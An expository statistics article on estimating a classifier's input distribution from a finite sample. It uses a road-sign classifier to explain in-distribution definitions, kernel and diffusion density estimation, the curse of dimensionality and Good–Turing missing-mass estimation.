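# Estimating an unknown problem-space distribution from a finite sample, and what counts as an in-distribution input

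## The problem: one unknown distribution, one finite sample

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email as spam or a road sign as "no entry". Engineers usually build a classifier by collecting labelled examples and running a training procedure, which adjusts the program until its labels match those of the examples. They then use it on new inputs. How well it performs depends on how the new inputs relate to the examples. Statisticians describe that relation with a probability distribution, which specifies which inputs occur often, rarely or never. The examples are a finite sample from this distribution, which is itself unknown.

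This raises two questions. How much can we learn from a finite sample about the distribution behind it? And what makes a new input "in-distribution", meaning that it belongs to the distribution the classifier was built for? Researchers use the term in at least three senses, and the same photograph can be in-distribution in one sense but not in another.

### A road-sign classifier

Suppose an engineer builds a road-sign classifier from 1,000 photographs taken from moving cars. She sorts them into kinds by the combination of sign, weather and damage, so "stop sign, rain, undamaged" and "stop sign, rain, bent" are different kinds. Some kinds appear in dozens of photographs. Forty kinds appear exactly once, and these forty provide information about the kinds missing from the sample.

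The numbers are invented, but real sign collections are lopsided in the same way. In TT100K, a Chinese dataset, nearly half of the categories have fewer than ten examples each, according to *MFL-YOLO* (2023). Some kinds of damage are also rarer than others. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) uses inspection photographs from the UK highway authority, which include 184 cases of a detached or insecure sign face and only 20 of a vandalized one.

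Even with a large dataset, a classifier can still do worse on rare categories. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) pools public collections from around the world into a dataset of over a million images in 454 categories. ResNet50, a standard image network, labelled 92.6% of all test images correctly, but only 84.4% of those from categories with fewer than 50 test images. CLIP, a model already trained on pairs of images and text, cut the gap to under three percentage points, so knowledge from other data can partly make up for missing examples. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) reports a similar gap between common signs and rare ones, such as polar bear warnings. Its scores exclude every class with fewer than ten signs in the validation set, so they don't measure performance on the rarest signs.

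### The vocabulary

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) defines most of the terms needed here. The *problem space* is the set of all inputs that can meaningfully receive one of the classifier's labels. For the road-sign classifier, it contains every possible photograph of a sign on the list. A photograph of a cow lies outside it, as does a photograph of a real road sign that is not on the list. The *problem-space distribution*, or true distribution, describes how likely inputs from this space are to occur. The *problem-space sample* is the finite set drawn from that distribution, here the 1,000 photographs. An *estimated distribution* is any approximation of the true distribution computed from the sample, whether explicitly or inside a model. The *generalization area* is the region of inputs that a given classifier labels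 correctly. It depends on the classifier as well as the data, so two networks trained on the same photographs can have different generalization areas.

Lust and Condurache trace errors to either the model or the sample. The model is at fault when its architecture or training procedure cannot separate the classes. The sample may be at fault because it is sparse, with too few foggy photographs to show the boundary between the 50-limit and 80-limit classes. It may also cover only one region of the problem space, as when all the cars drove in summer, or have the wrong proportions. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes this last case as a distorted sampling process, which reaches the full range of inputs but gives some important regions far less weight than they have in the true distribution. More photographs from the same cars will fix sparseness, but not missing regions or wrong proportions.

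Most of the theory assumes *independent draws from a fixed distribution*, meaning that every photograph comes from the same process and none affects the next. The probabilities for separate photographs then multiply, so a kind that makes up one photograph in a thousand has a chance of 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, of being absent from the engineer's whole sample of 1,000. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so ten frames of the same stop sign contain little more information than one.

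*Density* is probability per unit of volume around a point. Theory usually treats photographs as points in a continuous space, where any exact point has probability zero, so points are compared by their density instead. If the brightness of signs, on a scale from 0 to 1, is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the density is 5 within that interval (because 5 × 0.2 = 1) and 0 outside it. The *support* is the smallest closed region that holds all the probability, in this case the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. A bell curve never reaches zero, so its support is the entire line, and for distributions like this, saying that an input lies within the support means very little.

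*Test error* is the share of mistakes on examples held back from training, and it estimates an average over the distribution. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, write this average, the risk, as R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], the expected loss of classifier h on a random input X whose correct label is Y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a mistake. A low average loss can hide a region where the classifier does badly. Suppose rare signs make up 1% of inputs, and a classifier gets all of them wrong along with 1% of the common ones. Its overall error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%.

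The average also holds only for the distribution that supplied the test examples. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) tested three recent sign-recognition systems on video from moving vehicles instead of the usual single images, and each system scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on a standard detection measure.

One remedy is a detector, an additional program that scores each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. A *false alarm* occurs when the detector rejects an input from the true distribution. If a car passes 200 signs in an hour, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly reject about ten of them. After a rejection, the classifier can *abstain*, meaning it returns no label and leaves the decision to a person or another system. Mishra and colleagues' system does something similar when it marks a sign as "unknown" because the evidence from successive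 frames is too inconsistent.

### Three things that "in-distribution" can refer to

People may call a photograph in-distribution because it shows a sign on the list (the problem space), because such photographs turn up on the road (the true distribution), or because it falls where the estimate built from those 1,000 examples puts a fair amount of probability (the estimated distribution). A photograph can meet or fail each of these conditions, but the true distribution covers only inputs in the problem space, so only six of the eight combinations are possible.

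| Photograph | In the problem space? | Occurs under the true distribution? | Covered by the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign on a sunny day | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop sign half buried in snow, a kind absent from the sample | yes | yes | no |
| Stop sign in a typeface that no authority uses, otherwise ordinary | yes | no | yes |
| Stop sign on the sea floor | yes | no | no |
| Decorative board that looks like a direction sign | no | no | yes |
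| Cow | no | no | no |

The entries are simplified. Densities usually fall off gradually, so somebody has to choose the cutoff for "yes". Cars also encounter decorative boards, so their cameras receive some images from outside the problem-space distribution.

The snow-covered sign and the decorative board are the difficult cases, and Mishra and colleagues encountered similar ones on Indian roads. Their classifier, which has 41 categories, labelled 75% of signs correctly in dense city traffic but only 37% in a video of unusual signs. Some of the unusual signs belonged to the classifier's categories but had non-standard physical forms, so they were valid inputs that the training data did not cover. Others belonged to none of the categories. The 37% figure combines both kinds, comes from a single video, and includes signs that the system failed to locate, so it does not show how much each kind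 reduced accuracy.

The most worrying single case was a decorative blue board that the classifier labelled "direction" with 89% confidence. Mishra and colleagues attribute the mistake to the board's close resemblance to real direction signs. Although classifier confidence is not a density estimate, a density estimate based on appearance could easily make the same mistake.

A model can also accept invalid inputs that resemble nothing in the sample. *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives an example on the line from −10 to 10. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a set of contrast examples is spread evenly between 2 and 3. A program that accepts everything below 1.5 separates the two sets with no training errors. It also wrongly accepts everything from −10 to 0, but this doesn't lower its training score because neither set has data there.

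Sometimes the problem space itself is in doubt. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark in which classifiers sort scanned documents into sixteen categories, and several research groups have tested detectors on documents that supposedly fell outside it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) points out that these documents included receipts and business cards, although the benchmark's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. The benchmark's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so the groups could not have known this. Their tests therefore counted it as a mistake when a detector accepted a receipt, even though the receipt had a correct label. Receipts from a different collection could still count as out-of-distribution because of their source, but that is a different sense of the term from having no correct label.

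Published definitions also mix the senses. Lust and Condurache count inputs as out-of-distribution if they are valid but lie in a region "not covered by the distribution estimated after training", or if they "do not even belong to the problem space". The snow-covered stop sign meets the first condition. The cow and the decorative board meet the second, even though the estimate covers the board. Neither condition refers to the true distribution. Yet when Lust and Condurache turn to detection methods, they describe the task as finding inputs that stem from a different distribution than the training data, which is about where an input came from.

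*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), defines in-distribution data as the "samples and semantic meaning implied by the training set" and everything else as out-of-distribution. Training sets can therefore have holes. If a collection of cat and dog photographs lacks certain breeds, those breeds are out-of-distribution, even though they are obviously cats and dogs. Under this definition, the engineer could bring the snow-covered stop sign into the distribution by photographing a few and retraining, whereas a definition based on the true distribution would have included the sign from the start.

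### Aleatoric or epistemic?

The names for uncertainty are a second source of confusion. In their 2020 survey, Lust and Condurache call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it stems from the available sample and *epistemic* when it concerns the model. Most authors instead use aleatoric for noise that no further data would remove, as with a sign too blurred for anyone to read, and epistemic for ignorance that further information would remove. Valdenegro-Toro therefore counts uncertainty from small training sets and gaps in them as epistemic, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses "finite-sample epistemic uncertainty" for the part that depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset. The engineer's doubts about her forty one-off kinds are thus aleatoric in the 2020 survey and epistemic in most other work.

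Even the majority usage is unsettled. *Machine Learning* (2025) warns that authors do not apply the two terms consistently, and *Position* (2025) finds contradictory definitions of epistemic uncertainty, including one that equates it with the density of the training data.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that more data of the same sort does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In one example, the only possible inputs are 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label at 1 equals a hidden bit. A million more examples from the same source provide no information about the bit, but a single example at 1 reveals it. Young also considers the case where a small fraction of the draws land at 1 and the labels there are noisy. A sample of n draws then provides almost no information about the bit unless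 that fraction is at least of order 1/n. This suggests that the engineer with 1,000 photographs can learn practically nothing about kinds much rarer than one in a thousand unless she looks for them specifically.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what makes a new photograph in-distribution. Some consider an input in-distribution if its estimated density is high. *AP-OOD* (2026) defines an out-of-distribution input as one whose density falls below a threshold, and in practice uses a computed score in place of the density. Others consider an input in-distribution if it came from the same source as the sample, whatever it looks like, and *COMBOOD* (2026) states the detection task this way. A third group considers an input in-distribution if the sample is enough to determine which label it should get.

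## Estimating the distribution from the sample

All three positions depend on the sample, so it matters how much we can learn about the true distribution from it. The simplest estimate is the *empirical distribution*, which assigns probability 1/n to each of the n sample points and zero everywhere else. For the engineer with 1,000 photographs, each photograph gets a probability of 0.001.

When every input is a single number, this crude estimate comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose the engineer reduces each photograph to the brightness of its sign. For any level t, she can count the share of photographs with brightness at most t. Plotted against t, these shares form the *empirical distribution function*, a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The true distribution function, F(t), is the probability that a new sign has brightness at most t. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart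 inequality*, gives the history. Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the staircase converges to the true curve. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz bounded the likely size of the gap in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. In the form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses, the largest gap between the two curves is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

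Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 0.043. If 30% of the photographs have a brightness below 0.45, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true share is between 25.7% and 34.3%, and the same margin holds at every brightness level simultaneously. The bound requires independent draws but assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The margin shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,400 photographs.

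A margin of 0.043 is also of little use for rare values. Reeve proves a sharper, one-sided bound that varies along the curve. For n = 1,000, it implies with 95% confidence that in the lower tail, where F(t) is at most 0.01, the staircase exceeds the true curve by no more than about 0.009, compared with a one-sided margin of 0.039 for the whole line. The absolute error is smaller in the tail, but it can still be almost as large as the probability the engineer wants to estimate.

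In more dimensions, similar guarantees hold for simple families of regions, such as boxes, but no guarantee can cover all regions at once. For example, the region containing only the 1,000 sample points has probability 1 under the empirical distribution but probability 0 under any continuous distribution.

### Why the sample needs an assumption

The same defect makes the empirical distribution useless for judging a new photograph. If the true distribution is continuous, the new photograph will almost certainly differ from all the old ones, if only slightly in brightness, so its estimated probability is zero. A photograph of a cow also gets zero. To tell the two apart, the engineer has to treat each observation as evidence about nearby points. This requires assuming that the density is *smooth*, meaning that it changes only gradually from one point to the next.

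This is a version of the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Observed cases do not imply anything about unobserved ones unless we add a premise that the two resemble each other. Smoothness is such a premise, and the sample cannot establish it because any finite set of points is compatible with both a smooth density and one with narrow gaps between the points.

Devroye (1987), in *A Course in Density Estimation*, shows how much must be assumed about a density to guarantee an accurate estimate. He calls a class of densities "fat" if no estimation method can make the worst-case error over the class shrink to zero as the sample grows. The densities on the interval from 0 to 1 that never exceed 2 form a fat class, so limiting the range and height is not enough. Smoothness alone is not enough either, because the single-peaked densities with infinitely many continuous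 derivatives also form a fat class. Combining the two kinds of condition can give guarantees, for example for densities on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope changes at a limited rate.

Devroye also shows that the kernel estimator, described below, converges to the true density, whatever it is, if the user shrinks the bandwidth suitably as the sample grows. But without further assumptions, nobody can say in advance how large a sample would guarantee a close estimate.

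### Histograms and kernels

A histogram is the simplest way to build in smoothness. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, works through the construction for data in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1:

1. Divide the cube into bins with sides of length h. There are about (1/h)^d of them, each with volume h^d.
2. Count the share of the sample in each bin.
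3. Divide this share by h^d to get the estimated density everywhere in the bin.

If 130 of the 1,000 photographs have a brightness between 0.45 and 0.50, the estimated density there is 0.13/0.05 = 2.6.

The *kernel estimator* avoids the arbitrary bin edges. It replaces each sample point with a small smooth lump of probability 1/n, usually a bell curve, and adds up the lumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ (1/h^d) K(‖x − Xᵢ‖/h).

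Here X₁ to Xₙ are the sample points, K is the *kernel*, which sets the shape of the lump, and h is the *bandwidth*, which sets its width. The estimate depends strongly on the bandwidth and very little on the shape. *Density Estimation* illustrates the bandwidth's effect with 1,000 draws from a density that has five narrow spikes on top of a broad hump. A bandwidth of 0.05 gives a reasonable estimate, while 0.005 makes it much too rough and 0.5 makes it much too smooth.

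The reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error. *Bias* is the difference between the average estimate over many hypothetical samples and the truth. *Variance* measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next.

In one dimension, the average estimate at x is ∫K(u) p(x − hu) du, a weighted average of the true density around x. Expanding p(x − hu) in powers of h gives p(x) − hu·p′(x) + ½h²u²·p″(x), plus smaller terms. The middle term averages to zero because the kernel is symmetric. This leaves a bias of about ½h²p″(x)∫u²K(u) du, so the estimate is too low at peaks and too high in valleys. More generally, with a suitable kernel, the bias in any dimension is at most a constant times h^b, where b describes how smooth the density is. For b = 2, the density has, roughly, bounded second derivatives.

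The variance of p̂(x) is of order 1/(nh^d), because p̂(x) is an average of n independent terms, one for each sample point. Each term is of size 1/h^d if its point lands near x, which has a probability of order h^d, and is otherwise close to zero. The variance of one term is therefore of order 1/h^d, and averaging divides it by n.

Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so it is at most

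A·h^(2b) + B/(nh^d)

for some constants A and B. Widening the bandwidth raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when the two are of the same order, which happens at h ∝ n^(−1/(2b+d)). Substituting this back gives an error of order

n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

No method can improve on this rate. *Density Estimation* states that, for any estimator, some density of smoothness b leads to an average squared error of at least a constant times n^(−2b/(2b+d)). Statisticians call such a rate *minimax* because it is the smallest achievable worst-case error.

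In practice nobody knows the constants, so users choose the bandwidth by *cross-validation*. They leave out one sample point at a time, estimate the density from the rest, and choose the bandwidth that does best on the omitted points. This usually works well, but exact duplicates in the data, such as identical frames in an engineer's video, drive the chosen bandwidth to zero.

Bias also makes the usual error bars unreliable. At the best bandwidth, bias and random variation are of similar size, so an interval that reflects only the random variation will miss the true density more often than it should. Strictly, it is an interval for a smoothed version of the density. A narrower bandwidth reduces the bias but makes the estimate less accurate overall.

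### The curse of dimensionality

The rate n^(−2b/(2b+d)) gets much slower as the dimension d grows, because d appears only in the denominator of the exponent. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online course notes, discusses how large a sample each dimension needs to reach the error bound that 100 points achieve in one dimension. If we ignore differences in the constants, the required sample size for b = 2 is 100^((4+d)/5).

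| Dimension d | Sample size needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 251 |
| 3 | 631 |
| 4 | 1,585 |
| 6 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63,096 |
| 10 | about 398,000 |

At d = 100, the formula gives about 4 × 10^41. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates.

Points in many dimensions are far apart, which makes the distribution hard to estimate. If 1,000 points are scattered evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, the distance from a new point to the nearest of them is on average about 0.0005 in one dimension. *The curse of dimensionality* gives a lower bound of 0.41 for this average in ten dimensions, and halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many points. A kernel estimator needs several observations close to x, but in ten dimensions a smaller cube that holds 1% of the volume has sides of length 0.63. Averaging over a neighbourhood that wide blurs most of the detail the engineer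 might want to see.

In theory, extra smoothness can compensate for high dimension. With b = 10 and d = 10, the rate is n^(−2/3), not much worse than the one-dimensional rate of n^(−4/5) for b = 2. However, the engineer would have to assume that much smoothness, and kernels that exploit b > 2 must take negative values in places, so the estimated density can be negative.

*Density Estimation* calls precise estimation in high dimensions "hopeless" and suggests less ambitious goals. One option is to fix the bandwidth and estimate the blurred density, where the error shrinks at a rate of about √(ln n / n) in any dimension. Another is to assume that the coordinates are independent, or that they depend on each other only in pairs, which reduces the task to estimates in one or two dimensions. Either way, the notes count an estimator as adequate if it finds the regions with large amounts of probability.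 This standard is sensible for many purposes, but it does little to ensure accuracy in the regions in between.

### Where the estimate is worst

The rates so far describe an average over the whole space. To judge one photograph, the engineer needs to know how wrong the estimate might be at that photograph. A more careful version of the variance calculation shows this. In one dimension, the variance of the kernel estimate at x is approximately p(x)∫K²/(nh), and in d dimensions the same argument gives p(x)∫K²/(nh^d). Taking the square root and dividing by p(x) gives the relative error from random variation:

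√( ∫K² / (n h^d p(x)) ).

We should expect roughly n h^d p(x) sample points in a region of volume h^d around x. The relative error is therefore about one over the square root of that number, which is around 10% with 100 photographs nearby and around 50% with four.

Absolute error, by contrast, is largest where the density is high, because the variance is proportional to p(x). An estimate can therefore have a small average squared error and still be wrong by a large factor in every low-density region.

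We can compute both kinds of error exactly for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table is for 1,000 draws and a Gaussian kernel, with the bandwidth set by a common rule of thumb (h = 1.06n^(−1/5), or about 0.27).

| Point x | True density | Average estimate | Random variation (standard deviation, relative to the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 3% too low | 4% |
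| 2 | 0.054 | 10% too high | 14% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 30% too high | 52% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 64% too high | 320% |

Any boundary that keeps most of the probability inside has to run through the thin regions. In this example, the points between −2 and 2 hold about 95% of the probability, and those between −3 and 3 hold 99.7%. The estimate at the boundary is fairly good if the engineer accepts excluding 5% of valid inputs, but it is typically wrong by half if she wants to exclude only 0.3%.

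Estimation is harder in ten dimensions than in one. With 1,000 draws from a ten-dimensional bell curve and the corresponding bandwidth rule, the random variation in the estimated density at the edge of the region holding 95% of the probability is about twelve times the true density.

A large relative error in the estimated density moves the boundary only a little where the density drops steeply, because a small step outwards is enough to offset the error. At x = 3 on the bell curve, an estimate that is 50% too high shifts the boundary outwards by only about 0.13. The same error could move the boundary across the whole of a long, nearly flat tail, such as one made up of unusual signs that are all about equally rare.

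### Flows and diffusion models

Neural networks can also estimate distributions, and they produce far more convincing images than kernels do. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) surveys the two main families, flow models and diffusion models.

A *normalizing flow* starts with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve with as many dimensions as the data, and moves its points with an invertible map T. If the map stretches the area around a point to twice its volume, the density there halves. In general,

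ln p(T(z)) = ln p₀(z) − ln |det ∇T(z)|,

where p₀ is the simple density and the determinant is the factor by which T stretches volume near z. Training adjusts T so that the sample points get as high a density as possible. To find the density of a new photograph, the engineer runs the map backwards to get z and applies the formula.

*Flow matching*, a more recent method, trains a network to move points gradually from the simple distribution towards the data. Kunkel and Trabs (2025) prove in *On the minimax optimality of Flow Matching* that if the network is large enough to fit its training objective perfectly, the result is a kernel estimator. The simple distribution acts as the kernel, and the small amount of noise left at the end acts as the bandwidth. Under this condition, flow matching has the same strengths and weaknesses as kernel estimation.

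A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to the sample images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. The best possible prediction determines the *score*, ∇p(x)/p(x), which is the gradient of the log density and points in the direction where the density rises fastest. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and follows the score in many small steps as the noise level falls.

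Perfect training would defeat the purpose here too. Mirafzali and Marinescu give the formula for the network that minimizes the training error exactly. Its output is a weighted average of the training images, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance. As the noise shrinks, the nearest training image gets all the weight, so the model can only reproduce its sample, and the estimate is again the empirical distribution.

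In practice, diffusion models usually produce new images, which means that their fit is imperfect in a useful way. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including the network's architecture and stopping training before memorization begins. The smoothness assumption therefore remains, but it is now built into the network and its training procedure, where it is much harder to state than a bandwidth.

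Some evidence suggests that these hidden assumptions lead to stable estimates. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe an experiment in which two denoising networks, trained on separate halves of a large image collection, learned nearly the same function. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025) extends this work to a network that outputs log probabilities. One part of the network's training objective concerns how the log probability changes with the image, and another keeps the values consistent across noise levels. The estimated log probabilities did not depend on which images the network had seen in training.

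This is a good reason to doubt that learned densities merely reflect the particular sample they were trained on. It is weaker evidence that they are correct, because two networks with the same built-in assumptions can share a bias, as two kernel estimates with the same bandwidth do.

Low-density regions also cause difficulties for diffusion models, because computing the score involves dividing by the density. For their proofs, Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, use a kernel-based score estimator that they set to zero wherever the estimated density is too low to trust. The cutoff is the density estimate that about ln N sample points would produce if they all lay exactly at the point being evaluated, where N is the number of points used. For a sample of 50,000, that is roughly eleven points.

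### Intrinsic dimension

Diffusion models can be trained on realistic collections of images, which would be impossible if the curse of dimensionality applied in full. The usual explanation is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Photographs of one stop sign differ in distance, angle, lighting and a few other respects, so they lie close to a curved surface of low dimension, a *manifold*, inside the space of all possible pixel values. The number of independent directions along this surface is its *intrinsic dimension*.

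Ordinary density doesn't work in this setting. *Density Estimation* gives the example of points on a circle in the plane. The circle has no area, so the probability per unit of area is infinite on it and zero elsewhere, and squared error no longer makes sense. Theorists therefore often measure error with the *Wasserstein-1 distance*. If the two distributions are thought of as piles of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* that this distance remains meaningful even when the two distributions lie on separate surfaces.

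Fu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model can reach a Wasserstein-1 error of order n^(−(b+1)/(d+2b)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the intrinsic dimension and must exceed 2. For b = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 25 times as much data. If d were 3,072, the number of coordinates in the small colour photograph, that factor would have more than 300 digits.

The theorem requires the data to lie exactly on a smooth, closed manifold, and the density along it to be smooth and stay above some positive minimum. The bound also contains a constant that grows as a power of the number of pixels, and that power increases with d. The result describes how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, but for a real sample the bound may be far too large to be informative. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) finds that the rate also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

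Other results relax some of these conditions. Road signs fall into separate classes with empty space between them, which conflicts with the requirement of a minimum density on a single connected surface. Wu and Cai allow the data to lie on several flat subspaces and assume no smoothness. They show that reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−max(k,2)) samples, where k is the largest dimension among the subspaces. For k = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000 samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. They prove this only for their kernel-based score estimator and leave neural networks for future work. Kunkel and Trabs show that even the ordinary kernel estimator benefits from low intrinsic dimension close to the manifold, although its formula does not include the manifold.

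In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) don't assume that the data lie on a manifold. They define intrinsic dimension d by how many small balls it takes to cover most of the probability, and obtain an error of roughly n^(−1/d). However, the size of the network in their theorem grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

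Chakraborty and colleagues also trained diffusion models on generated pictures of goldfish, soap bubbles and basenji dogs. The image generator that produced the pictures had 128 adjustable inputs, but only 10 or 100 of them were allowed to vary, and the rest were fixed at zero. The diffusion models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 of these pictures. At every sample size, the models trained on the 10-dimensional pictures produced images closer to held-out pictures than the models trained on the 100-dimensional ones did, according to a standard image-quality score. This supports the claim that intrinsic dimension matters, but it does not test the predicted exponent.

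### Why closeness in Wasserstein distance is not enough

These results don't show that the engineer could use a diffusion model trained on enough photographs to estimate how likely a new one is. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the empirical distribution, with no network or smoothing, approaches the true distribution at the same rate of roughly n^(−1/d). Yet this estimate gives every unseen photograph a probability of zero.

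An estimate can be close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance even if its density is wrong everywhere. Suppose the true density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the estimate consists of 1,000 evenly spaced points with probability 0.001 each. Turning the true distribution into the estimate means moving all the probability to the nearest points, an average distance of 0.00025. The Wasserstein distance is therefore tiny, but the estimated density is infinite at the 1,000 points and zero in between.

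Smooth estimates can fail in the same way. If a density is uniform over a ten-dimensional unit cube, and the probability inside a ball of radius 0.1 is moved just outside the ball, the density at the ball's centre falls from 1 to 0, while the Wasserstein distance changes by less than one ten-billionth. A small Wasserstein-1 distance guarantees that any quantity that changes slowly from one input to the next has nearly the same average under both distributions, but the density at a single point is not such an average.

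Devroye defends such global measures of error and considers accuracy at individual points much less important for most applications. He prefers half the area between the true and estimated density curves, which equals the largest error in the probability of any region. An estimate can be excellent at several points and still have an infinite total probability. His argument is convincing for generating images or computing averages. But calling a particular photograph in-distribution because its estimated density is high requires the estimate to be accurate at that point, which a small global error does not guarantee.

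Diffusion models may most easily learn where the data lies. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models with only roughly accurate scores. These models approach a distribution that lies close to the right manifold much faster than anyone could learn the true distribution on it. The density of the learned distribution stays within a constant factor of the true density near the manifold but loses the fine detail. Such a model could help the engineer recognize that an image of a cow is far from her road-sign data, but it would be less useful for deciding which of two road signs is rarer.

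Wasserstein distance also changes little when an estimate omits a rare kind of input. If snow-covered stop signs make up one input in a thousand, an estimate could leave them out and move their probability to clean stop signs, and the distance would change by at most a thousandth of the gap between the two kinds. The total probability of the kinds absent from a sample, the *missing mass*, is a separate quantity, which the engineer can estimate without knowing the density of any of those kinds.

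## Estimating how much the sample has missed

Under the empirical distribution, the missing mass is always zero. The engineer has good reason to doubt this, because forty of the kinds in her sample appear only once, and she would have missed each of them if she had skipped the photograph that shows it.

### The Good–Turing estimator

The standard estimate of the missing mass is

F₁/n,

where F₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. For the engineer this is 40/1,000, so there is an estimated 4% chance that the next photograph shows a kind she has never seen. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, recounts that Alan Turing's team found the formula while deciphering the Enigma code, and that Turing's co-worker I. J. Good later showed that its bias is small.

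We can derive the estimate by leaving out one photograph at a time:

1. Set one photograph aside and treat the other 999 as the sample.
2. Check whether its kind is absent from the 999. This happens exactly when the photograph is the only one of its kind.
3. Do this for every photograph and take the share of those whose kind was absent, which is 40/1,000.

The draws are independent, so the photograph set aside is equivalent to a fresh draw made after the other 999. The chance that its kind is absent from those 999 therefore equals their missing mass.

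A kind with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass after n draws is Σ p(1 − p)^n, summed over all kinds. The average value of F₁/n is Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws (*Forking*, 2026). F₁/n is therefore slightly too high on average, since a sample of 999 photographs misses slightly more than a sample of 1,000. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) gives this bias as 1/n times the expected total probability of the kinds seen exactly once, so here it is at most 0.1 percentage points.

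Chance variation matters more. Maurer proves that the root-mean-square error is at most √(7/n), or about 0.084 for 1,000 photographs, twice the engineer's estimate, but this bound has to hold for even the least favourable distribution. If we treat the counts of different kinds as independent, the variance of the error is about (F₁ + 2F₂)/n², where F₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. With fifteen such kinds, the typical error is √70/1,000, or about 0.8 percentage points.

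F₂ also indicates how much more data would help. One more photograph lowers the expected missing mass by Σ p²(1 − p)^n, which is about 2F₂/n². With fifteen kinds seen twice, another 100 photographs should lower the missing mass from 4% to about 3.7%. If no kind appeared twice, the missing mass would probably consist of many very rare kinds, and another 100 photographs would hardly reduce it.

These calculations assume independent draws. If the camera records ten frames of every sign, no kind appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero however much the engineer has missed. The result also depends on how she defines a kind. Also sorting the photographs by time of day would split some kinds into several that each appear only once, raising the estimate. The 4% applies only to the source of the sample. If all the cars drove in summer, it is the chance that a photograph from another summer drive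 shows an unseen kind.

An older remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one to the count of every possible kind before working out the shares. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, explains that estimates need some such correction because relative entropy, a common measure of error for probability estimates, becomes infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to anything that can happen. But Laplace's rule requires a complete list of possible kinds, and the result depends heavily on the list's length. Suppose the engineer has seen 120 kinds. If she lists 500 possible kinds, the rule gives the unseen ones a total probability of 380/1,500, or 25%. If she lists 2,000, it gives them 63%. The Good–Turing estimate is 4% in both cases because it doesn't use the list.

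### From kinds to distances

If the engineer stops sorting photographs into kinds, every new one counts as unseen, because no two are exactly alike. Maurer instead counts a new input as missed if it lies farther than a chosen distance r from every sample point. The estimate is the share of sample points that lie farther than r from all the others. If 40 of the 1,000 photographs have no neighbour within r, the estimate is again 4%.

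The leave-one-out argument still works, but bounding the error is harder because kinds are separate categories, whereas a photograph can be close to two others that are not close to each other. Maurer avoids this difficulty in bounding the bias. With a ball of radius r around every sample point, removing one point uncovers only the region that no other ball covers. These regions do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and removing a point uncovers a probability of at most 1/n on average. Maurer combines this with a variance bound, which he credits to Sourav Chatterjee, and obtains the same limit on the root-mean-square error, √(7/n), or about 0.008 for 100,000 photographs.

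The bound on the missing mass does not depend on the dimension or require smoothness, whereas the error of a density estimate shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions as the sample grows. This is because the missing mass is a single average over the whole distribution, so every sample point contributes a yes or no to its estimate, while only the few points near x contribute to an estimate of the density at x.

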